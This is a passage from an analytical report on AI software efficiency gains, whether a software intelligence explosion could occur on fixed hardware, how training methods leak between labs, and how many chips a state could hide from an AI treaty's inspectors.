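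As a check, Byrnes takes nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. If this is roughly right, software in the broad sense, including data, improved 100-fold at the scale of GPT-2, nearly doubling each year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of that gain came from replacing LSTMs. Small-scale progress seems to be slower than the headline estimates, but still substantial.

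Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches a similar rate by another method in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, which ran to 2025 and has larger totals than the later version. In the earlier version, software efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of this 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so measuring from after its adoption would give a much lower rate for pre-training.

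Forethought thinks that even these figures may understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated the compute saving from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2, but two other studies found savings that grow with compute, one reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. Little is known about post-training. Reasoning training seems to need scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before there is any success to reward, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. But nobody has measured how the saving from reasoning training changes with compute. Filtering training data may become less useful with scale, since one study found that it helps small training runs and harms sufficiently large ones.

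Forethought argues that scale dependence can be evidence either for or against the view that software progress would nearly stop if compute stopped growing. Past progress at a fixed scale was slower than people believed, which is a reason to expect less of it in future. But larger training runs let researchers try methods that they could not usefully have tested before, so what they found at 10^18 FLOP may be a poor guide to what they would find if compute stopped growing at 10^32 FLOP.

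A cap on the size of training runs would slow AI more than the usual estimates suggest, because part of the measured software progress came from growth in compute that the cap would prevent. It would be harder to hold software back while compute keeps growing, which is what "AI 2040" proposes, with training runs that reach 10^32 FLOP in 2035. The benefits of scale-dependent methods become more obvious as training runs grow, so researchers need less skill to notice them. Forethought gives the example of a world that had missed the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so its discovery would be hard to prevent for long.

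### The cost of finding new methods

Methods that need large training runs to be useful don't necessarily need them to be discovered. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presented Sanderson and colleagues' findings, and a commenter in its LessWrong discussion disputed the claim that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop, pointing out that the three largest had all begun at tiny scale. Sanderson and colleagues' paper allows for this, since it classifies methods by the scale at which their benefits appear, not the scale at which they were conceived.

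Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they built on. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total compute used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

The original transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do the same work in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

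Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under hypothetical compute limits. About half needed no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

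The catalogue probably understates the compute that innovation takes. It includes the experiments in published papers, but not the failed ideas or preliminary work behind them. It usually leaves out later tests at larger scale, though a developer might be reluctant to risk an expensive training run on a new method without them. It also excludes all post-training and the internal discoveries of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers under a compute cap would adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and keeping their chips busy for longer. Some innovations that count as prohibited in Barnett's figures might therefore still have been developed, using less compute.

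Barnett also doesn't weight the innovations by their value, so half of the innovations can't be read as half of the progress. The transformer, which accounts for 72% of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, could still have been developed under either cap. It is less clear whether the Chinchilla correction could have been. Byrnes points out that it took many very large training runs to expose the error in the older rule, and that the error hardly mattered until developers were training at that scale.

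Discovering software innovations also takes increasing amounts of compute. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chip prices fell. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Capping compute at those levels might then slow progress noticeably, even though the caps would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

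### If growth in compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about software under limited compute. They assume that the only input to software research is compute for experiments. Written with S for software efficiency and X for experimental compute, their model is:

dS/dt = k × S^(1−β) × X^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and k is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much faster research goes when researchers have more compute for experiments. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software gets better. If experimental compute keeps growing at a steady rate, software settles into steady growth too:

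growth rate of S = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

If training compute and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of software, so effective compute grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues argue that growth in METR's time horizons would slow in proportion. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would instead double every 14.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which its compute spending grows more slowly after about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These dates already look too late, because they are based on time horizons doubling every 7 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are around four months. The change of pace is also a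 problem for the model, which starts from the observation that compute and time horizons had both grown at constant rates.

The evidence for the model supports its assumed link between training compute and capability, but doesn't test whether experimental compute drives software progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Qwen models, a single slope relating time horizons to training compute explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between model families and benchmarks. Historical data can't easily isolate the effect of experimental compute, because compute, research staff and investment all grew together.

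Barnett's findings and this model conflict less than they seem to. Barnett asks whether a small budget would have been enough to produce each innovation. The model concerns the pace of the whole field, which depends on how many experiments researchers can run. A laboratory with eight H100s could have invented many of the methods in Barnett's catalogue, but it couldn't have run the experiments for all of them at once, as well as all the experiments that failed. Even in the model, software keeps improving when experimental compute, X, is held constant, with S growing in proportion to t^(1/β), where t is time. If β is 1, for example, software gains the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Barnett also finds that innovations take more compute each year, which is consistent with ideas becoming harder to find, as in the model.

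The remaining disagreement is about the role of human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues leave research labour out of their main model, partly for simplicity, and add it in an appendix. With labour included, slower growth in compute has the full effect only if labour also grows more slowly. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expected that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that developers would make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. This intermediate view seems the most plausible as long as humans do most of the research.

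### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems can do AI research, better software increases the amount of research labour. More copies of a more efficient model can run on the same chips, or each copy can think better with the same computation, and their work makes the software more efficient again. The term "software intelligence explosion" refers to AI progress that accelerates because of this loop, without any growth in hardware.

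Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Forethought measures this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose software efficiency doubles, so that the same chips provide twice as much research labour. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, and the doubled labour completes it in the same time as the last one. If r is above 1, the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

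In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. The table applies this to a hypothetical case in which the first doubling takes six months, AI systems do all the research labour, and nothing else slows progress. Ten doublings are roughly a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
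|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | Thousands of years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | About 3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | About 15 months |

These are the bottom of Forethought's range for r, the threshold for acceleration (r = 1), Forethought's median estimate, and the top of its range. If the probability is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that r is above 1, so the estimate is compatible with either a rapid explosion or a process that quickly fizzles out. A commenter on Forethought's paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, complained that its 40 pages and elaborate simulation don't make clear enough how crude the inputs are. That seems fair, since a small change in r around 1 reverses the conclusion. Any acceleration would also end eventually, because software efficiency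 has some limit.

The main objection is that AI researchers would still need compute for experiments. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, α is the weight of labour in research, experimental compute has the remaining weight, and r measures the returns to both together. On fixed hardware, AI labour grows with software efficiency but experimental compute doesn't, so progress accelerates only if α × r is above 1. That requires a labour weight above about 83% if r is 1.2, but only about 28% if r is 3.6. Their main model sets α to zero, which rules out an explosion by assumption.

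That formula may even overstate how well labour can replace compute, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage. With too few chips, a million excellent researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. The counterargument is that they would learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments better, running smaller versions and abandoning failures sooner. More efficient software would also let the same chips train more experimental models of a given quality. How far these gains can make up for scarce compute depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work in large training runs. If many of the best methods look mediocre until tried at full scale, extra researchers can't find them without enough chips to run full-scale tests.

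Scale dependence also makes r harder to estimate from history. If, at fixed compute, software efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, the same growth in research effort produced roughly half as many doublings. Correcting for this would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.65, well below the threshold. This is a rough illustration, and the true value could be higher if Forethought is right about new methods at larger scales. But it shows that the case for an explosion depends heavily on separating software progress from compute.

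The evidence from 2026 is mostly about how much research AI systems can do, not about how much software progress is possible on fixed hardware. Anthropic reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind that figure, so it needs independent confirmation. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't measure the increase in research output, because a company that automates a quarter of its work may still spend most of a project waiting for the same training runs.

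OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted 4 to 8 hours. Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026).

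Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested agents on questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. If this is typical, AI systems are much better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones to run and what the results mean. A laboratory short of compute would mainly need the second skill, because it couldn't run many uninformative experiments.

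## Why software spreads more easily than hardware

A laboratory that can't afford many experiments can use the results of laboratories that can, but it has no comparable way to use their chips. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, and excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. A chip is both rival and excludable. A training method is not rival, since any number of developers can use it at once, and it stops being excludable once it is published.

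### Ideas and chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) rates the inputs to AI on four properties that matter to a regulator: how easy they are to detect, how easy they are to withhold from others, how easy they are to measure, and how concentrated their supply is. Compute scores "high" on all four. Algorithms score "low" on ease of detection and ease of withholding, and "medium" on the other two. These ratings are judgements, but they have concrete reasons behind them.

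Chips need power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before cooling. At that rate, the 150,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would draw about 190 megawatts. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of them, depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chips also fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. Not every fault destroys a chip, but a project that can't buy replacements will have fewer working chips over time.

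A project can also rent chips from a cloud company, perhaps in a country with looser rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists this as a way around some forms of verification. But the cloud company still holds the chips and can cut the customer off. Sastry and colleagues point out that the owners of hacked computers can likewise expel the hackers after detecting the intrusion.

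A stolen training method, unlike stolen chips, can't be taken back once the theft is discovered. The owner also still has the method, so nothing goes missing that might reveal the theft. Taking a paper off the internet doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. An inspector outside a data centre might be able to estimate the number of chips from the power supply, but can't tell which training method they are running.

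Governments can use patents, contracts and criminal law to protect information, but these work poorly across borders. Sastry and colleagues also worry that restrictions on AI knowledge would hold back law-abiding researchers while foreign ones ignored the rules.

### How software gets out

Publication is the easiest way for software advances to spread. A paper is available to laboratories worldwide on the day it is published, often with working code. It can also describe which ideas failed, which saves readers from repeating the experiments.

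Some developers release a model's weights, which anyone can then download and run. This is a partial exception to the rule that compute can't be copied, because whoever downloads the weights benefits from training compute that somebody else paid for. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. The weights reveal the model's architecture, but not its training data or most of the training procedure.

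Weights are also bulky, which makes them easier to guard than ideas. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up nearly 700 gigabytes, while the paper describing the model is a few dozen pages long. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, suggests limiting the data that can leave a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, sending DeepSeek-V3's weights would take about eight days, even if nothing else used the connection, whereas sending a page of equations would take a few thousandths of a second.

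Researchers can also carry ideas out in their heads. The AI Futures Project considers algorithmic progress "often memorizable" and expects algorithms to leave even a guarded facility mainly through people. It says that researchers who came and went regularly would "almost certainly" report most of the algorithms to their governments. Today's companies do not confine their researchers. California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. People who change jobs also bring skills they have never written down.

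Thieves can take material that nobody could memorise, such as the full training code, large datasets and model weights. An outsider may break into a company's network, or an employee with legitimate access may copy the files. The AI Futures Project calls it "incredibly difficult" to protect algorithmic secrets against the most capable states, although it thinks weights need protection against those states once AI systems match top human experts.

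Anyone who can use a deployed model can collect its answers and train another model on them (distillation), without the developer's consent and without breaking into its systems. The imitator acquires some of the model's abilities without learning how the developer produced them. Companies can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but they still have to answer questions from millions of customers.

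Finally, somebody else may make the same discovery. *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered it first and kept it secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician there, devised one version in 1973, and three researchers at MIT independently found the same method, now called RSA, in 1977. The American government then tried to restrict access to RSA and failed. Sastry and colleagues take this as a warning for anyone hoping to control AI algorithms.

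Pruet and colleagues distinguish technological secrets from "social secrets", such as what ministers said in a meeting. Somebody clever enough can work out a technological secret without access to the people who hold it. A capable AI system might do so too, and Pruet and colleagues suggest this could happen inside a small data centre that outsiders can't observe. If AI systems become good researchers, a covert project may need only a rough idea of what the leading projects have achieved, rather than a leak.

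### What travels well and what doesn't

"AI 2040" separates software that spreads easily, such as new architectures and better optimisers, from software that doesn't. The second group includes huge libraries of training environments, software and hardware designed for each other, and scale-dependent algorithms. The table adds two more kinds, training recipes and unwritten know-how.

| Kind of software | What it consists of | How well it travels |
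|---|---|---|
| Architectures and optimisers | Equations and short programs | Very well, even by memory |
| Training recipes | Settings and the order of training stages | Well if written down, but they may need adjusting for a different model |
| Training data and environments | Very large collections of files | Badly by paper or memory, well by theft, partly by imitation |
| Designs fitted to particular chips | Code written around the hardware's strengths and limits | Badly to a project with different chips |
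| Scale-dependent methods | Often a short description | The idea travels well, but a small project gets less benefit |
| Unwritten know-how | Habits and judgement | Slowly, with people |

The transformer's central operation shows how compact an architecture can be:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the words it is reading, and d is the length of each row in Q and K. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K scores how relevant each word is to each other word. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a manageable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The model then uses these weights to average the rows of V, so each word takes in information from the words most relevant to it. A competent programmer who has seen this line can write the operation in a few minutes.

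A training environment is a task with an automatic grader, such as a faulty program to repair and tests that the repaired version must pass. A single environment is easy to copy, but a developer may need a great many, too many for a departing employee to remember. A project that has only heard about such a collection still has to build its own.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most software progress. If so, most of the gain would be hard to pass on through papers and conversations. But a model trained on excellent data produces useful training data for other models, so other developers can get some of the gain by imitating it. The AI Futures Project wants the public to keep access to frontier models under Plan A, which would let covert projects do the same.

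Software written for particular chips is less useful on others. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. It wrote much of its training code to work around those connections. A covert project using Huawei chips would have to redo a good part of that work, but it could still copy the general idea of having chips communicate and compute at the same time.

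A scale-dependent method is easy to explain, but a small project benefits less from it than a large one. In the earlier example, the older method's excess loss falls three-quarters as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the newer one's, so the compute saving grows with the cube root of the compute the newer method uses. A covert project training with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would get a saving about 4.6 times smaller than theirs. If the leaders saved a factor of 20, the covert project would save a factor of about 4, which is still worthwhile.

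Know-how is the hardest to assess because, by definition, nobody has written it down. It includes recognising why a training run has gone wrong and guessing which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale. A state can develop these skills in its own researchers, particularly if they hold legitimate AI jobs before joining a secret project.

The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects if nearly all research were public, 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded facility but could go home, and 14% if they couldn't leave or communicate with anyone outside. If these are shares of the gain in orders of magnitude, a tenfold improvement by legitimate developers would give a covert project improvements of about 4.7-fold, 3-fold and 1.4-fold. The AI Futures Project calls the estimates very rough, and its members say they aren't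 security experts. The order of the estimates is more credible than their exact values. Some software wouldn't leak even with full publication, because the plan would keep weights, many datasets and some training settings inside the data centres.

### The transformer, 2017 to 2022

"Attention Is All You Need", published by Google researchers in June 2017, introduced the transformer, and Google released code for it. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in June 2018. Google followed with BERT in October, making the weights public, and the Chinese company Baidu published a similar model called ERNIE in April 2019. Because Google had published its work, OpenAI could use one of the decade's most valuable architectural advances within a year, and Baidu within two, without stealing it.

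The eight researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 had all left Google by 2023, several of them to found AI companies. Another, Łukasz Kaiser, joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its reasoning models.

The abilities of the largest transformers spread much more slowly. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020 but didn't release the weights, and only a few organisations could afford to train a similar model. According to Sastry and colleagues, the first groups to replicate it either had a lot of compute or had received large grants from organisations that did. Meta released a model of the same size in May 2022.

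This case shows how fast an idea spreads when its inventors want it to. A covert project would mostly want things that others were trying to keep from it, so the spread of reasoning models is a better test.

### Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. It also showed that performance improved with more of this training and with more computation when answering. It didn't publish the method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly, it said, to keep a competitive advantage.

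DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining the method. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day.

The central method turned out to be simple. The model attempts problems with answers that a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without first seeing any worked examples of reasoning, and its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Neither company relied on the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders had expected o1 to use. DeepSeek's paper described its unsuccessful attempts with them, so later developers could skip those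 experiments.

Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned to solve arithmetic puzzles. They reported spending less than $30. But their model was good at little else, and DeepSeek's own results show how much a large model still mattered. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on the competition when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's outputs. R1 had 671 billion parameters, and both its weights and the method were now public.

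It isn't clear how much DeepSeek discovered independently. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs, while DeepSeek has denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so copying its answers could have given DeepSeek only part of what it needed. Every competitor had also learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and was worth devoting compute to, which may have been the most useful information.

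OpenAI also kept its secret for longer than the four months between o1 and R1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI employees saw an internal project called Q* as a possible breakthrough, and in July 2024 that later work based on Q* aimed to improve reasoning. If that work led to o1, at least 14 months passed between the early results and a public recipe. OpenAI seems to have protected the idea fairly well until it released a product that used it.

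### The lag of open-weight models

Analysts also measure how long open-weight models, whose weights are public, take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

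Open-weight developers stay this close to the frontier with advantages that a covert project might lack. They have their own chips and strong researchers who produce many of the advances themselves. They can hire openly, raise money from investors, learn from millions of users, and test and query the leaders' products as soon as they appear. If a covert project could stay equally close, it would seriously undermine an agreement to slow AI down.

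The lag reflects both software and compute, so it isn't a measure of how much software has leaked. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, the lower of the combined rates given earlier. A developer four months behind then has about 40% of the leaders' effective compute. If it used a tenth of their training compute, the formula E = S × C implies that its software was four times as efficient as theirs. Leaked methods could at most have made its software as efficient as the leaders'. Any further advantage would have to come from its own discoveries, from imitating larger models or from tailoring its model too closely to the benchmarks.

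Other features of the comparison make the lag look too short. The lag is measured from a closed model's release, but by then the leading companies have used their best models internally for some time. Benchmarks may also miss weaknesses that appear in long or unusual tasks.

On the other hand, a state could give a covert project advantages that no open-weight developer has. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, a small fraction of the 150,000 in the earlier example. A state could also have its intelligence services steal methods that commercial rivals have to rediscover. The open-weight lag is good evidence that methods spread quickly among well-equipped developers, but weak evidence of how far behind a covert project would be.

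### Laboratories that publish less

The leading laboratories have become much more secretive since 2017. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in some detail, and it released the full weights by the end of the year. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, its training compute or how OpenAI assembled the data. Sastry and colleagues contrasted these two reports in early 2024 and expected frontier developers to share less about their algorithms, which would affect how quickly methods reached other researchers.

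There is some evidence that secrecy slows the spread of software. If all software spread freely, developers would be about equally efficient, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found differences of up to 61-fold. Some of these differences may reflect deliberate choices, such as using more training compute to make a model cheaper to run, but others very likely come from methods and data that companies keep secret.

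The known cases of rapid spread are also a biased sample. Outsiders know about reasoning models because the secret got out, but they can't list the secrets that have been kept. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its work on public-key cryptography until 1997, two decades after others had published the same ideas. If nobody had rediscovered those ideas, outsiders might not have known they existed.

But secrecy at the leading laboratories matters less if their competitors publish. The innovations in Barnett's catalogue were described in papers, and they account for much of the pre-training behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. As American laboratories have become more secretive, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have released weights and detailed reports. A covert project can use all of these, and it needs only one competent developer to publish each idea.

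Secrecy therefore seems able to delay the spread of a single, easily described method by about a year, and by less once a product shows that the method works. It probably protects large datasets and accumulated know-how for longer. An agreement that has to last a decade can't rely on one-year delays, though it could benefit if the most important methods were ones that spread slowly.

### Chips and fissile material

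People who want to govern AI through compute often compare chips with uranium. To make a nuclear weapon, a country has to mine and enrich uranium or produce plutonium, which takes large facilities that inspectors can monitor. Training a frontier model also takes large facilities, filled with chips that the developer has to obtain. In both cases, the same industry serves peaceful and dangerous purposes, and there is a simple measure of how close someone is to a dangerous use, which is the level of enrichment for uranium and perhaps training compute for AI.

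Inspectors follow uranium from the mine to the reactor, and Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that verified accounting of AI chips could support a treaty in a similar way. Chips may be easier to control at the source than nuclear goods. Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

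Other parts of nuclear inspection don't carry over to AI chips. Uranium's radioactivity helps officials find it at borders and check what a facility has been doing with it, but chips emit nothing distinctive. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and can be reused afterwards. It can run a weather model one day and train a forbidden AI system the next, so inspectors may need to know how its owner is using it. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify the use of information technology. Nuclear inspectors can also check compliance without learning much about how a country designs its centrifuges or missiles, and it's unclear whether AI inspectors could do their job with such limited access.

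AI and nuclear weapons differ most in what information alone makes possible. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to build one, because the builder also needs the material and a good deal of practical skill. Model weights have no nuclear equivalent, because they are information that lets anyone who has them skip training, the stage that needs the most chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that releasing weights threatens controls on compute in a way that publishing weapon designs never threatened controls on uranium.

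The amount of highly enriched uranium a bomb needs depends mainly on physics. A better design can reduce it, but not to a few grams, so nuclear inspectors can use the same threshold for decades. The threshold for AI keeps moving because software improves. If software efficiency improves threefold a year and the improvements spread to everyone, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 400 of the same chips in five years, running for the same length of time. Sastry and colleagues expect software and hardware progress to weaken many controls on compute in this way, and think societies should use the time those controls provide to prepare their defences.

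## What a covert project could do with few chips and leaked software

A covert project can use better software to train a dangerous model only if it has enough chips. How soon it could do so depends mainly on how many chips it has hidden and how quickly it gets better methods. Both are hard to estimate, but a simple calculation relating them shows which uncertainties matter most.

### How many chips a state could hide

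The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute to a covert project (80% interval). The estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of the violation. It covers the compute hidden at the start of the deal, not what would still be hidden years later. Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors would fail to locate 1.5% of chips, which is close to the top of this range.

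When the plan came out, the median estimate of the covert project's stock was 1.5 million H100e, with an 80% interval of 200,000 to 2.8 million. That estimate doesn't account for the chance that somebody finds the project. In the branch of the scenario in which China cheats, the AI Futures Project assumes a smaller stock of about 500,000 H100e. That is about 0.25% of the world's compute at the start of 2029 in the scenario, which is about 200 million H100e, about half of which are used for AI research and development. A stock of 1.5 million would be 0.75%.

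All of these figures are above the 150,000 in the earlier example, which used a forecast of China's chips at the end of 2027. A stock of 500,000 is small by the standards of 2029, but it is nearly five times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. At 40% of their rated speed, 500,000 H100e would perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days.

### Smuggled chips in China

Smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced AI chips into China despite US export restrictions in place since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

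Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Half of these come from a single case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then scaled the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by their likely sales and got a median of 700,000.

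The agreement between these two figures supports them only modestly, because both rely on several of the same cases and each has a wide range. The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%.

CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates aren't independent. Trade records are a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling through Malaysia would produce a gap like that, although trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons.

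Smuggling matters to Plan A because inspectors would rely on sales records to trace many of the chips outside large data centres, and a smuggled chip's records name the wrong owner. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the 660,000 H100e smuggled by then would be about 0.3% of the world's compute in 2029, within the AI Futures Project's range. If smuggled chips remained 3% of a growing world stock, they would amount to 6 million H100e, more than twice the top of that range.

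But smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Selling them is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them, and many buyers are presumably companies with ordinary data centres that inspectors could visit under an agreement. Plan A would also put the supply of new chips under joint control, which today's export rules don't do. The smuggling figures are good evidence that chips get past export controls, but weaker evidence of how many would stay hidden once inspectors could enter the country.

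### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined which parts of an AI agreement would stop working as the compute needed for a violation falls. They expect inspectors to keep control of chips in monitored data centres, where inspectors can check each chip and, in the worst case, shut the facility down. They expect the same for new chips, which come from a handful of factories. The search for chips that are already hidden fails, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

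If inspectors control all new chips, they need to search only for those that existed when the agreement began. Public records give a rough idea of where that search would start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips.

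That is far below the 98.5% that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to locate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and had no access to confidential sales records, power to inspect buildings or intelligence service. Still, inspectors would have to find most of the 98.5% by using powers that no inspectorate has yet used on AI chips.

Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The most distinctive feature of such a facility is its cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that the world had only about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. On the paper's figures, 500,000 H100s would need about 650 megawatts. The same computing capacity in 2029 would draw less power because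 newer chips do more work per watt, but probably still enough to interest anyone monitoring the electricity supply.

Inspectors can also look for the other things a data centre needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests examining the records of companies that supply specialised components, and inspecting suspicious sites. It also proposes that inspectors check a building's design, as nuclear inspectors do, for rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

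A large project also has to employ researchers, operators and cooling technicians, and deal with hardware vendors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes. It predicts that whistleblowers would come forward, because states would sign such an agreement only if concern about AI were widespread. That is plausible, but much less so in a country where exposing a state secret can lead to a long prison sentence or worse.

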